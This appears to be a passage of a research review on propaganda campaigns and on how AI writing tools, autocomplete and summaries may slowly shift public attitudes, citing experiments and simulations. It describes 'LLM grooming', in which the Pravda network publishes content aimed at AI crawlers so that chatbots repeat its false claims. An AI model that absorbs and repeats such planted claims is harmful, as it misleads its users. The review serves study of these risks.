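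The estimate of how many posts were fabricated is less certain. The leak contained 30,215 posts from one year. King and colleagues multiplied that number by about five, because they had found about five times as many apparent commenter accounts in the district as the emails mentioned. They then assumed a similar number of fabricated posts per internet user in the rest of the province and the country, which gave 448 million posts a year. About 212 million of these would have gone to commercial sites, among about 80 billion other posts, or roughly one in 380. The published figure of one in 178 seems to come from dividing the 80 billion by all 448 million, more than half of which went to government sites. If the fabricated posts were evenly spread, someone who read 100 posts a day on commercial sites would see one about every four days.

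King and colleagues could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone, but they did establish that a government considered posts without arguments worth producing in enormous numbers. This supports the idea that campaigns can make a view look ordinary less than one might expect. Thousands of tributes to martyrs could suggest that everybody reveres them, but a government that wanted to change what people consider normal would presumably post them steadily. The posts came in bursts around riots and festivals, which fits distraction better.

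### Everyday posts from the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, based in St Petersburg, kept up a steady supply of ordinary material. It had about 400 staff, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, and its posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. People counted as reached may not have read the posts that appeared in their feeds.

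The US Justice Department indicted 13 Russians over the operation in February 2018, and four months later a congressional committee published an updated list of 3,841 Twitter accounts linked to the agency. For *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) collected nearly 1.9 million mainly English-language tweets that 1,311 of these accounts had posted since June 2015. They sorted most of the 1,311 accounts into five types by reading their tweets.

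The accounts that made the agency notorious impersonated angry Americans on the right and left. But about 42 percent of the tweets that Linvill and Warren classified came from two other types of account. The first type was a group of 54 accounts with names such as @TodayPittsburgh, most of which posed as local news services and linked to real regional news. On one day in December 2015, @KansasDailyNews tweeted that a county had found new revenue in an oil well and that a sheriff was getting calls about the welfare of some horses. The second type was a group of 110 accounts that played hashtag games, in which users compete to finish a phrase. Many of their jokes had nothing to do with politics, but others attacked Hillary Clinton or immigrants.

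The local news accounts posted at a fairly constant rate throughout the period, while the angry accounts posted in bursts. *Troll Factories* compares the types of account to the interchangeable parts of an industrial system. *That Uplifting Tweet You Just Shared?* makes the same comparison for individual personas, such as "Melanie" and "Tyra", which the agency quickly replaced when they were shut down.

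Even the angry accounts posted a lot of entertainment. Cirone and Hobbs (2022), in *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, had three people label each of 900 tweets from the months before the 2016 election. Among the left-wing impersonators, the share of tweets about politics or social justice fell from 54 percent between June and September to about 35 percent in October and November, while the share about music and other entertainment rose. Among the right-wing impersonators, the political share stayed at about three quarters. The labellers agreed only moderately, but an automated analysis of the wording showed the same change.

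Cirone and Hobbs suggest that the agency may have wanted to distract left-wing users from the election, much as the Chinese commenters changed the subject. Entertainment could also have attracted followers or helped the accounts avoid detection, and some of the change may have been accidental. The tweets don't show which explanation is right. For slow drift, it matters more whether the everyday posts pushed readers towards any common view. News about horses in Kansas doesn't make a disputed practice seem normal. Sorting tweets by topic and party can't show whether the same assumption recurred in the background. Finding that out would require something like Gerbner's counts of who gets hurt in television drama.

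Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that these aren't the only measures of the agency's success, because it also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust.

### Companies and their supporters

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments before it repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that state investigators found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

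Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 US cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketing. These firms put names and addresses they already held on comments those people had never agreed to, and one firm took its names from a data breach. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

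Internal documents showed that the campaign was meant to create the appearance of "widespread grassroots support" and give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An official who already favours a decision may still find it useful to point to millions of citizens who seem to agree.

A 19-year-old Californian had meanwhile submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of the rules, and investigators couldn't identify the source of another 1.6 million on the same side. By these figures, about 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality and about 8.5 million opposed it. The commission repealed the rules anyway, so a simple count of comments evidently didn't decide the matter. The case is good evidence that an industry will pay for apparent public support, but no evidence that the support changed the outcome or anyone's opinion. According to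 Schneier on Security (2021), investigators detected the scheme because it was relatively crude, and AI is making it possible to generate comments that seem genuine.

In 2018 Amazon began paying some of its own warehouse workers to post about their jobs on Twitter, where the company faced criticism over working conditions. According to an internal description obtained by The Intercept, Amazon planned to choose workers for their "great sense of humor" and train them to answer critics, including politicians, bluntly. The scheme was codenamed "Veritas". According to press accounts at the time, the workers received a paid day off and a $50 gift card.

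Bellingcat's *Amazon's Online Bezos Brigade Unleashed On Twitter* (2019) counted 53 of these accounts, 29 of them American. They were easy to find because nearly all posted through the same marketing software and their display names included "Amazon FC Ambassador" or a translation. Some passed from one worker to another, including one that belonged first to Michelle and then to a man called Rafael.

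The ambassadors' display names revealed their employer, so readers could discount what they wrote. The scheme therefore lacked the main feature of a synthetic consensus, speakers who seem to have no connection with whoever benefits. According to The Irish Times' *Amazon abandons influence campaign designed to attract staff*, senior executives were unhappy with the scheme's poor reach, and Amazon eventually shut it down and removed its traces. Parody accounts had also given the impression that some of the workers had gone rogue.

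Amazon's ambassadors mostly defended warehouse work explicitly, often in direct replies to critics. A campaign could also be subtler. Amazon owns Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, and a worker could post mostly about their dog and their commute, and occasionally about something the doorbell recorded while everyone was out.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

Researchers had a rare chance to observe the same Russian campaign with and without AI. DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and a professional design. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a network that spread false stories about Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

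Most of the site was filler. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, which the researchers had collected before the site was exposed. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles from other sites, largely the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From then on, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the published text sometimes included the model's remarks about its instructions, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively.

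Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier period before the change. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a text spreads across more topics, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, but the model clearly allowed the operators to start from mainstream articles and add the slant afterwards, whereas previously they had to find articles that were already slanted.

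The filler was probably meant mainly to make the site look real, so that readers would believe the occasional invented story. It resembled the agency's local news accounts in that respect, but DCWeekly's filler also had a consistent slant. An article about a tax dispute might never mention Ukraine, but the instructions could still give it a cynical tone about the American government. A regular reader would have seen the same attitude in thousands of articles on unrelated subjects, which makes this the closest of the documented campaigns to deliberate slow drift.

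The site's articles also shifted towards guns and crime, possibly by accident. A classification model scored articles for how clearly they mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They think the operators may have wanted a more varied and realistic site, but say the change could also have been an unintended result of using AI. The switch to different source websites might explain some of it too. If Gerbner was right about television, a reader of the later site could have come to think America was more dangerous, whether or not anyone in Russia had planned it.

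Wack and colleagues tested whether mass production had made the articles less effective. They showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it. The 880 participants in the final analysis rated how much they agreed with the main claim of what they had read. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

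Of the evidence in these cases, this experiment comes closest to measuring an effect directly, and it shows that the operators could publish more without becoming less persuasive. But each of the chosen articles had a thesis, and readers answered a question about that thesis immediately after reading. The experiment doesn't show how months of slanted filler would affect someone who never thought about the slant. It also doesn't show how many people visited DCWeekly for its everyday articles, since the yacht story could spread on social media without them.

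### Campaigns since the spread of generative AI

Other operators have followed. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) describes a report by the social media analysis company Graphika on nine ongoing influence operations, some of which it linked to the governments of China and Russia. All nine were increasingly using generative AI for images, videos, text or translations, often badly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the operators' past clumsiness is a poor reason to expect such campaigns to stay ineffective.

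Cheaper production also lets more firms sell this kind of service. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was bringing down the "cost of entry". Meanwhile, three US agencies had cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations. With more operators and fewer investigators, the number of campaigns discovered may become a worse guide to how many exist.

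Wang writes in *Generative Propaganda Explained* that Chinese operations in Taiwan aim to normalise pro-Beijing narratives and reshape what feels "normal" online, beyond any particular election. According to press reports that Wang cites, Taiwan's National Security Bureau found over half a million AI-written or AI-altered posts in early 2025 that it linked to these operations. The number of posts doesn't show whether the operations are working. Measuring that would require asking Taiwanese people what they believe most others think about Beijing, and asking again later.

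### Writing for chatbots

A campaign can also try to reach people through the AI systems they consult. Some pro-Kremlin operations, including the Pravda network, seem to publish mainly for AI developers' web crawlers, a tactic that Schroeder and colleagues call "LLM grooming". The tactic appeals to operators because a user who would never open a Pravda page might accept its claims from a chatbot.

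Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading AI tools for *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* and found that the tools repeated false claims from the network 33 percent of the time.

Auditors have to ask about the claims they are checking, so that figure measures how a chatbot answers when someone raises the subject. It doesn't mean that a third of ordinary conversations, or even a third of conversations about Ukraine, contain Russian propaganda. The result also doesn't show whether the chatbot learned a claim in training, as the grooming theory proposes, or found it in a web search. If it came from a search, the developer could exclude the network's sites from the results without retraining the model. A false claim may also appear on Russian state media or social media, so the chatbot might have repeated it even if the network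 had never existed.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model the same questions with web search on and off, checking which pages its answers cite, and comparing claims that appeared only on the network with claims that circulated widely. They could also compare models trained before and after a claim first appeared.

Flooding probably works best on obscure subjects. A few hundred sites may supply most of what exists online about an invented scandal involving a minor official, but a campaign about cameras and privacy would have to compete with decades of existing writing. The Pravda network also spreads checkable claims, whereas an operator who wanted models to treat hallway cameras as unremarkable would have to change how models usually describe them. The audit's 33 percent doesn't show whether that is possible.

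### What the operators counted

The people who ran these campaigns seem to have known little about their effects. Zhanggong's propaganda office collected copies of posts from workers who wanted credit for them, and the broadband campaign's organisers wanted volume. Amazon's executives did look at reach and were disappointed. Linvill and Warren quote Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, who told a Senate hearing in 2018 that Russia "perceives its past efforts as successful". That may be true, but an agency that depends on government money has a strong incentive to report success.

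Investigators also know about these campaigns largely because something went wrong for the operators. Someone leaked the emails, the accounts shared a marketing tool, or an article still contained the instructions given to a model. More careful campaigns may have done better, but the known cases don't show how much better, and campaigns that stay hidden can also fail.

Platforms could find out more. When a platform removes a network, it can usually tell which users saw the posts. It could ask those users how many other people they think hold the view the network promoted, and ask the same question of similar users who saw none of the posts. The answers would need careful handling because campaigns choose their audiences, so people who saw the posts may have been more inclined to agree with them from the start.

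## The case that AI systems cause drift nobody intends

AI tools can also spread an attitude when people use them for ordinary tasks. Suppose a tenant asks a model to tidy up her complaint about the hallway camera. A neighbour replies using the ending his email program suggests, and another resident reads an AI summary of the exchange. None of them wants to change anyone's mind about cameras, and neither does the company that made the model. But if the same model is behind all three tools and tends to present cameras as normal, the complaint, the reply and the summary could each spread that attitude.

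Human editors have leanings too, but one may soften a complaint where another sharpens it, so much of the effect cancels out across thousands of editors. A model with millions of users applies the same leaning to all of them. People now send AI systems tens of billions of requests for writing help every month, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026).

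*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a much broader argument of this kind. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to keep them running. AI could gradually weaken that dependence without any system seizing power or anyone choosing the outcome. In culture, people have written the stories, passed them on and decided which to keep, so a custom that made everyone miserable had trouble spreading. If AI systems take over much of the writing, recommending and summarising, ideas might spread because they suit those systems, whether or not they suit people. Research on "machine culture", a term from Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, also examines how AI affects which ideas arise, spread and survive.

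That argument goes far beyond a claim about slow drift. Attitudes to cameras could shift by a few points while people kept full control of their culture, so evidence of such a shift wouldn't show that they were losing control.

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* suggests that because models predict text according to how frequent it is, they will tend to repeat majority accounts of history and science far more often than minority ones, without any political intent. If most existing writing mentions cameras without comment, the same tendency could make objections to them even rarer. This is an inference from how models work, and measuring what they do to real texts is a better test.

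### How rewriting changes a stated opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how far models shifted the posts and arguments they rewrote by scoring each text before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Their main analysis leaves out rewrites that ended up on the opposite side, because a user would probably notice and refuse to publish them. The researchers also counted these reversals, and the table gives their results for two of the nine models. Gemma 3 12B is a small Google model that anyone can download, and GPT-5.6 Luna is a newer proprietary model from OpenAI.

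| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

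On most of these topics, the reversals are overwhelmingly in one direction. Some look like failures to understand the post. One writer mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model turned this into a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag calling for climate action.

Automated classifiers labelled which side each rewrite was on, and on feminism they labelled only about 82 percent of human posts correctly. Random mistakes could hardly produce 61 percent in one direction and 0.4 percent in the other. But models tend to make writing friendlier, so a classifier that labelled a friendly tone as approval might produce some of that gap. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the scores respond to real differences in opinion. When they gave Gemma a conservative viewpoint to write from, its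 leaning in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

A model's stated opinion is a poor guide to how it will edit. Across models and topics, stated opinions correlated only moderately with the direction of edits (r = .41). On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to push other people's posts against it.

In a small check by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote 20 arguments that were supposed to agree mildly with the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", but most of the nine human readers classified every one of them as disagreeing. This doesn't establish that the model was defending AI, because the check covered a single proposition and Liu and colleagues noticed that models often mishandle negative wording such as "ban". Across all their propositions, such reversals made up less than 2 percent of GPT-5.4's results.

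Some of the distortion is also avoidable. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would and gave it more computation for reasoning, the share of positions that were preserved through both writing and reading rose from 59 to 78 percent.

In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the writer could edit it freely. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. When writers used AI, raters saw them as more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, more confident by 7.8, more optimistic by 9.6 and slightly less angry. The three models did not differ significantly in direction on any of these scales.

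Making everyone sound more extreme can move the average expressed opinion if one side is larger than the other, but not if the sides are equal. Suppose 70 of 100 tenants oppose cameras and 30 accept them. If a model makes everyone sound ten points firmer, the average expressed opinion moves four points against cameras. The extra optimism could have the opposite effect. The model might make a tenant's complaint firmer but also more cheerful, and her neighbours might conclude that the camera doesn't bother her much.

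Writers could have removed these distortions, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. In a further study, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme changed neither how often they edited nor which paragraph they preferred. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Generating several versions and having another model pick the least distorted one cut the added extremity by 55 percent, but writers liked the results less. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to fix the distortion, since people seem to value the confidence and clarity that come with it.

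The same project measured effects on another 8,798 readers. In one experiment, readers could send part of 20 pence to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times the amount and could return some. They sent about 1.6 pence more to authors who had used AI. In the other, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones. Both effects were larger where AI had distorted the writer more. But AI also distorted weak writers more than strong ones, so these comparisons were often between a polished paragraph and a poor one, and the polish alone might explain the difference.

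### How suggestions change the writer's own opinion

Experiments with autocomplete suggest that AI suggestions can change a writer's opinion as well as her text. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the study that started this line of research. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that he had biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without the assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

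Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments in *Science Advances*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift.

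About 30 percent of the autocomplete group accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. However, this comparison is weaker than the one between randomly assigned groups, because people who choose to refuse suggestions may differ from others in ways that affect their opinions.

To account for earlier opinions, the researchers in the second experiment asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people who received biased AI suggestions moved towards the position those suggestions favoured, while the control group's views didn't change. Warning people about the bias beforehand or explaining it afterwards made no difference. About three-quarters of participants with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science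 News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why writing with AI suggestions influences people more than reading the same points. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying a recording of each one's writing session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered a suggestion when the writer had paused, typically for two seconds. Writers who might have used the pause to search their memories began judging the suggestion instead, and then built on it. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always change the wording.

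This process could spread ambient content as well as arguments. Suppose a woman pauses while writing to a residents' forum about a lost parcel, and the assistant suggests asking the landlord to check the camera. She may accept because the idea is sensible, and her post then treats the camera as an ordinary way to settle the matter. Her neighbours read the suggestion as her own, so it gives them better evidence of local opinion than a story would.

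The autocomplete experiments don't show how often this happens. The researchers instructed their assistants to take a side, whereas undirected drift has to come from a tool's default leaning. They also measured opinions right after the writing task, and Dolan notes that the shift might fade over the following weeks or build up with repeated use. Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations for the shift, with different implications for whether it fades. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the AI's points might be fresh in their minds when the survey begins, in which case the effect would probably weaken as other things came to mind.

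### How readers respond to a neutral request

An experiment by Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, comes closer to undirected drift because one condition used a model without telling it to take a side. They compared AI-written and Wikipedia accounts of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for more academic representation of ethnic minorities.

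The 1,912 participants resembled the American population. Some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request. Other groups read summaries that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to slant towards liberals or conservatives. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice.

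*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), while those who read AI summaries written in response to a neutral request averaged 3.57. That 0.1-point difference is about a fifth of the shift in the first autocomplete experiment. The tasks and questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the effect may be much smaller when nobody has told the model to be biased.

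The comparison also can't show which text was closer to neutral. GPT-4o may have leaned left, Wikipedia may have leaned right, or both may have moved readers in the same direction by different amounts. The gap still matters for slow drift if people who once looked up a strike on Wikipedia now ask a chatbot.

This experiment resembles the parcel story more than the others do. A summary of a 1919 strike may have affected what readers thought of strikes today, though it needn't contain any argument about them. Karell, one of the researchers, chose obscure events because people already have firm opinions about famous ones, and expects that a summary of the September 11 attacks would have had no effect. Hallway cameras are probably somewhere between the two, since many people have lived with one but few have read much about them.

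Summaries with a liberal slant shifted the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while those with a conservative slant mainly shifted the opinions of conservatives. Two events are too few to tell whether this pattern is general or specific to strikes and student protests.

### How a leaning could feed on itself

A tenth of a point might grow if readers pass it on. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process by adding AI to a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

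new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of what her contacts appear to think

The number λ (lambda) measures stubbornness. At 1 she would ignore everyone else, and at 0 she would forget her starting opinion. AI affects what her contacts appear to think, because it edits or explains their posts. In the simplest version, it turns a real opinion x into

f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν (nu) is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. If m is 0.9, the AI moves every other opinion a tenth of the way towards ν. The effect is the same as giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" who holds the opinion ν and never changes it.

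Suppose that tenants' acceptance of cameras averages 0.40, ν is 0.60 and m is 0.9. Editing everybody's opinion once would raise the average by 0.02. But the tenants read the edited posts, adjust their opinions and post again. If all are equally stubborn and influence one another evenly, the model multiplies the initial 0.02 by

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, and the tenants' average settles at 0.438. With λ at 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, so the final shift is smaller than the initial one. Talking to one another therefore amplifies the AI's leaning only among people who give others enough weight. The average never passes ν, however impressionable people are.

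Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using the changes that Gemma had made to real posts. They assumed that 60 percent of users let the model edit everything they posted about abortion. They also assumed the users' opinions, how stubborn they were and the rule by which they updated their views. In the most favourable conditions, the final shift was 8.9 times the initial one, though it could still be small if the initial shift was tiny.

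In this model, the AI and people's starting opinions never change. If the tenants stopped using AI, their average would drift back to 0.40. A full feedback loop would also retrain the AI on what people write, and simple additions to the example show that this could shrink the drift, hold it steady or keep it going.

Suppose the developer trains the next model on the tenants' edited posts, which now average about 0.454, and ν falls from 0.60 to that figure. If the tenants still have their old starting opinions, their average drops back to about 0.41, so retraining corrects most of the leaning. But if new tenants have meanwhile replaced them and taken the prevailing 0.438 as their starting opinion, the average settles at about 0.44 and stays there even if everyone gives up AI. The average stops rising because the model and the tenants have converged.

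The drift continues only if new models keep leaning above the current average. If later stages of training place each new model 0.2 above that average, and each generation of tenants starts where the last one finished, acceptance rises by about 0.038 per generation and reaches 0.59 after five generations.

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that a loop of this kind can entrench existing beliefs. In their account, models learn beliefs from people, people grow more confident when they hear those beliefs back, and later models learn them again, while alternatives become rarer. They support this with a mathematical model, simulations in which language models stand in for people, and records of real conversations with GPT models. Only the conversations are evidence about real users. The diversity of ideas in them fell after new GPT versions came out, but this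 doesn't establish a loop, because new versions may also attract different users or different tasks.

There is laboratory evidence that people absorb an algorithm's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their judgement in about a third of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, and in only 0.3 percent of those where it agreed. Interacting with it made their judgements more biased. But participants knew that the researchers had trained the algorithm for this task, and few people have firm convictions about whether 12 faces are sad on average. A tenant forming an opinion about a camera outside her door has more reason to resist an algorithm's influence.

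### Models that lean in different directions

The worry about shared leanings assumes that different models lean the same way, and much of the evidence suggests that they do. In Röttger and colleagues' study, models from three companies distorted writers in similar ways, and the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested agreed on most topics. If the models are alike because they learned from much the same text, switching to a competitor would make little difference.

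Abortion is an exception. When Gemma rewrote posts, it turned about 17 percent of those against abortion into posts in favour, and fewer than 2 percent the other way. Grok leaned against abortion when it explained posts on X. Tsirtsis and colleagues attributed this to a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

A company can change a tool's leaning by editing one sentence, or it can withdraw the tool. LinkedIn, for example, dropped its post-improvement feature in 2026 after more than two years. Slow drift takes years, but a model may be in wide use for only a few months, so successive models would have to lean the same way. GPT-5.6 Luna leaned in the same direction as Gemma on feminism and gun control, but it reversed far fewer posts about feminism, and its reversals on atheism went slightly the other way.

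However, the opposite leanings of different models needn't cancel out for each person. Someone who reads Grok's explanations every day and someone who has another model edit all her posts might move in different directions. The two could then grow further apart while the national average stayed the same, the reverse of the mainstreaming that Gerbner found among heavy television viewers.

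## The case that everyday AI content changes little

A model's leaning can shift attitudes only if people read the text, take something from it and retain it. Sceptics doubt that this happens often. They draw on research that began with Paul Lazarsfeld's studies of American elections in the 1940s, which found that campaigns mostly reinforced voters' existing preferences and converted few people. In 1960 Joseph Klapper argued much the same about mass media in general. On this "limited effects" view, media have some influence, but family, friends, group loyalties and personal experience usually matter more.

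On this view, a tenant's opinion of hallway cameras depends far more on whether anyone has stolen her parcels, whether she trusts her landlord and what her friends say than on a short story about strangers.

### Scarce attention and the choice of what to read

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already contained far more false stories than anyone read, and a small group who sought them out did most of the reading. Generative AI could produce more stories, but people would have no more time to read them. Most people also get their news from the same few popular outlets, so they would hardly notice if false stories elsewhere became more convincing. The researchers relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and didn't rule out larger effects in other countries.

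The same argument applies to ambient content up to a point, but AI-written stories can also replace human-written ones that people already read. If the tenant's favourite magazine starts using a model for its weekly short story, she can read more AI text without spending more time reading. Choosing what she reads also doesn't protect her in the same way. People seek out misinformation because they like its message, but someone who picks a story about quarrelling neighbours hasn't chosen the camera in it. Sceptics could fairly reply that a human author might have used the camera too, in which case the replacement changes nothing.

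Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, extended the argument after the 2023 and 2024 elections, in which generative AI played a much smaller part than many experts had predicted. Meta, for instance, reported that less than one percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during those elections was AI-generated. That count covers only claims that someone checked, so it would have missed a parcel story.

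Simon and Altay argue more broadly that people are hard to influence. People tend to trust their own experience and intuitions over what others tell them. Public health campaigns against smoking achieve little compared with a rise in the price of cigarettes. Even long-term partners rarely change each other's politics much. They mostly agree from the start, and when their views converge, the cause is more likely to be shared circumstances such as having children or buying a home. Simon and Altay ask why an AI companion should succeed where a partner fails. This is a good argument against expecting AI to persuade people, but it applies less to ambient content, which isn't meant to persuade anyone. The evidence on couples does suggest, though, that slow changes in attitude may depend more on how people live than on what they hear.

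In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting, large-scale change in public opinion will remain difficult. They expect larger effects where governments control AI development and may build their preferred narratives into the technology. This exception resembles the worry about shared leanings, because a narrative built into a widely used model could reach people who never read political news.

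### Campaign contact before an election

The strongest evidence that persuasion is hard comes from American campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies. Most of them randomized which voters received a campaign's mail, phone calls, visits or advertising. Across the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election changed the choice of about one voter in 800. The largest effect consistent with the evidence was one voter in 175.

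Critics of the limited-effects tradition used to object that campaigns do persuade people but opposing campaigns cancel each other out. If so, each side's messages should still work on the voters who receive them. The experiments could test this, because a rival campaign didn't know which voters were in the treatment group and couldn't single them out for a reply. Kalla and Broockman found no average effect. Their explanation is that in the final weeks voters already know the main arguments and have a party label to go by, so another leaflet adds nothing.

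Three campaigns that varied the timing of contact fit this explanation. The table gives the change in support in percentage points. Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television, governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
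| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The effect of the television advertising had gone within a week.

A general election is an unusually hard case for persuasion, however, because voters can rely on party labels, which an issue like hallway cameras doesn't have. On ballot measures, which also lack party labels, campaign contact moved votes by about three points on average. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassing had raised support for a candidate by about 11 points when measured a week later. About a month after that, the estimate was still nine points, but it was too imprecise to establish that the effect had lasted. The near-zero result therefore applies to choices between candidates of different parties, and other opinions may be easier to move.

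### Russian posts in American Twitter feeds

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked survey answers to people's Twitter feeds because no researcher could randomly assign Russian propaganda to American voters before an election. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in three waves between April and late October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's own lists to identify the agency's posts.

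One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four of the agency's posts a day, with a median of zero, compared with averages of 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the agency's posts arrived through ordinary users' retweets. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of them in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the agency largely reached people who already favoured Trump.

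Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed themselves ideologically and estimated where Clinton and Trump stood, which let the researchers test whether the candidates had come to seem further apart. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with any of these changes. The researchers also estimated how voting under the actual exposure differed from a scenario in which nobody saw the posts. The difference was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 towards him.

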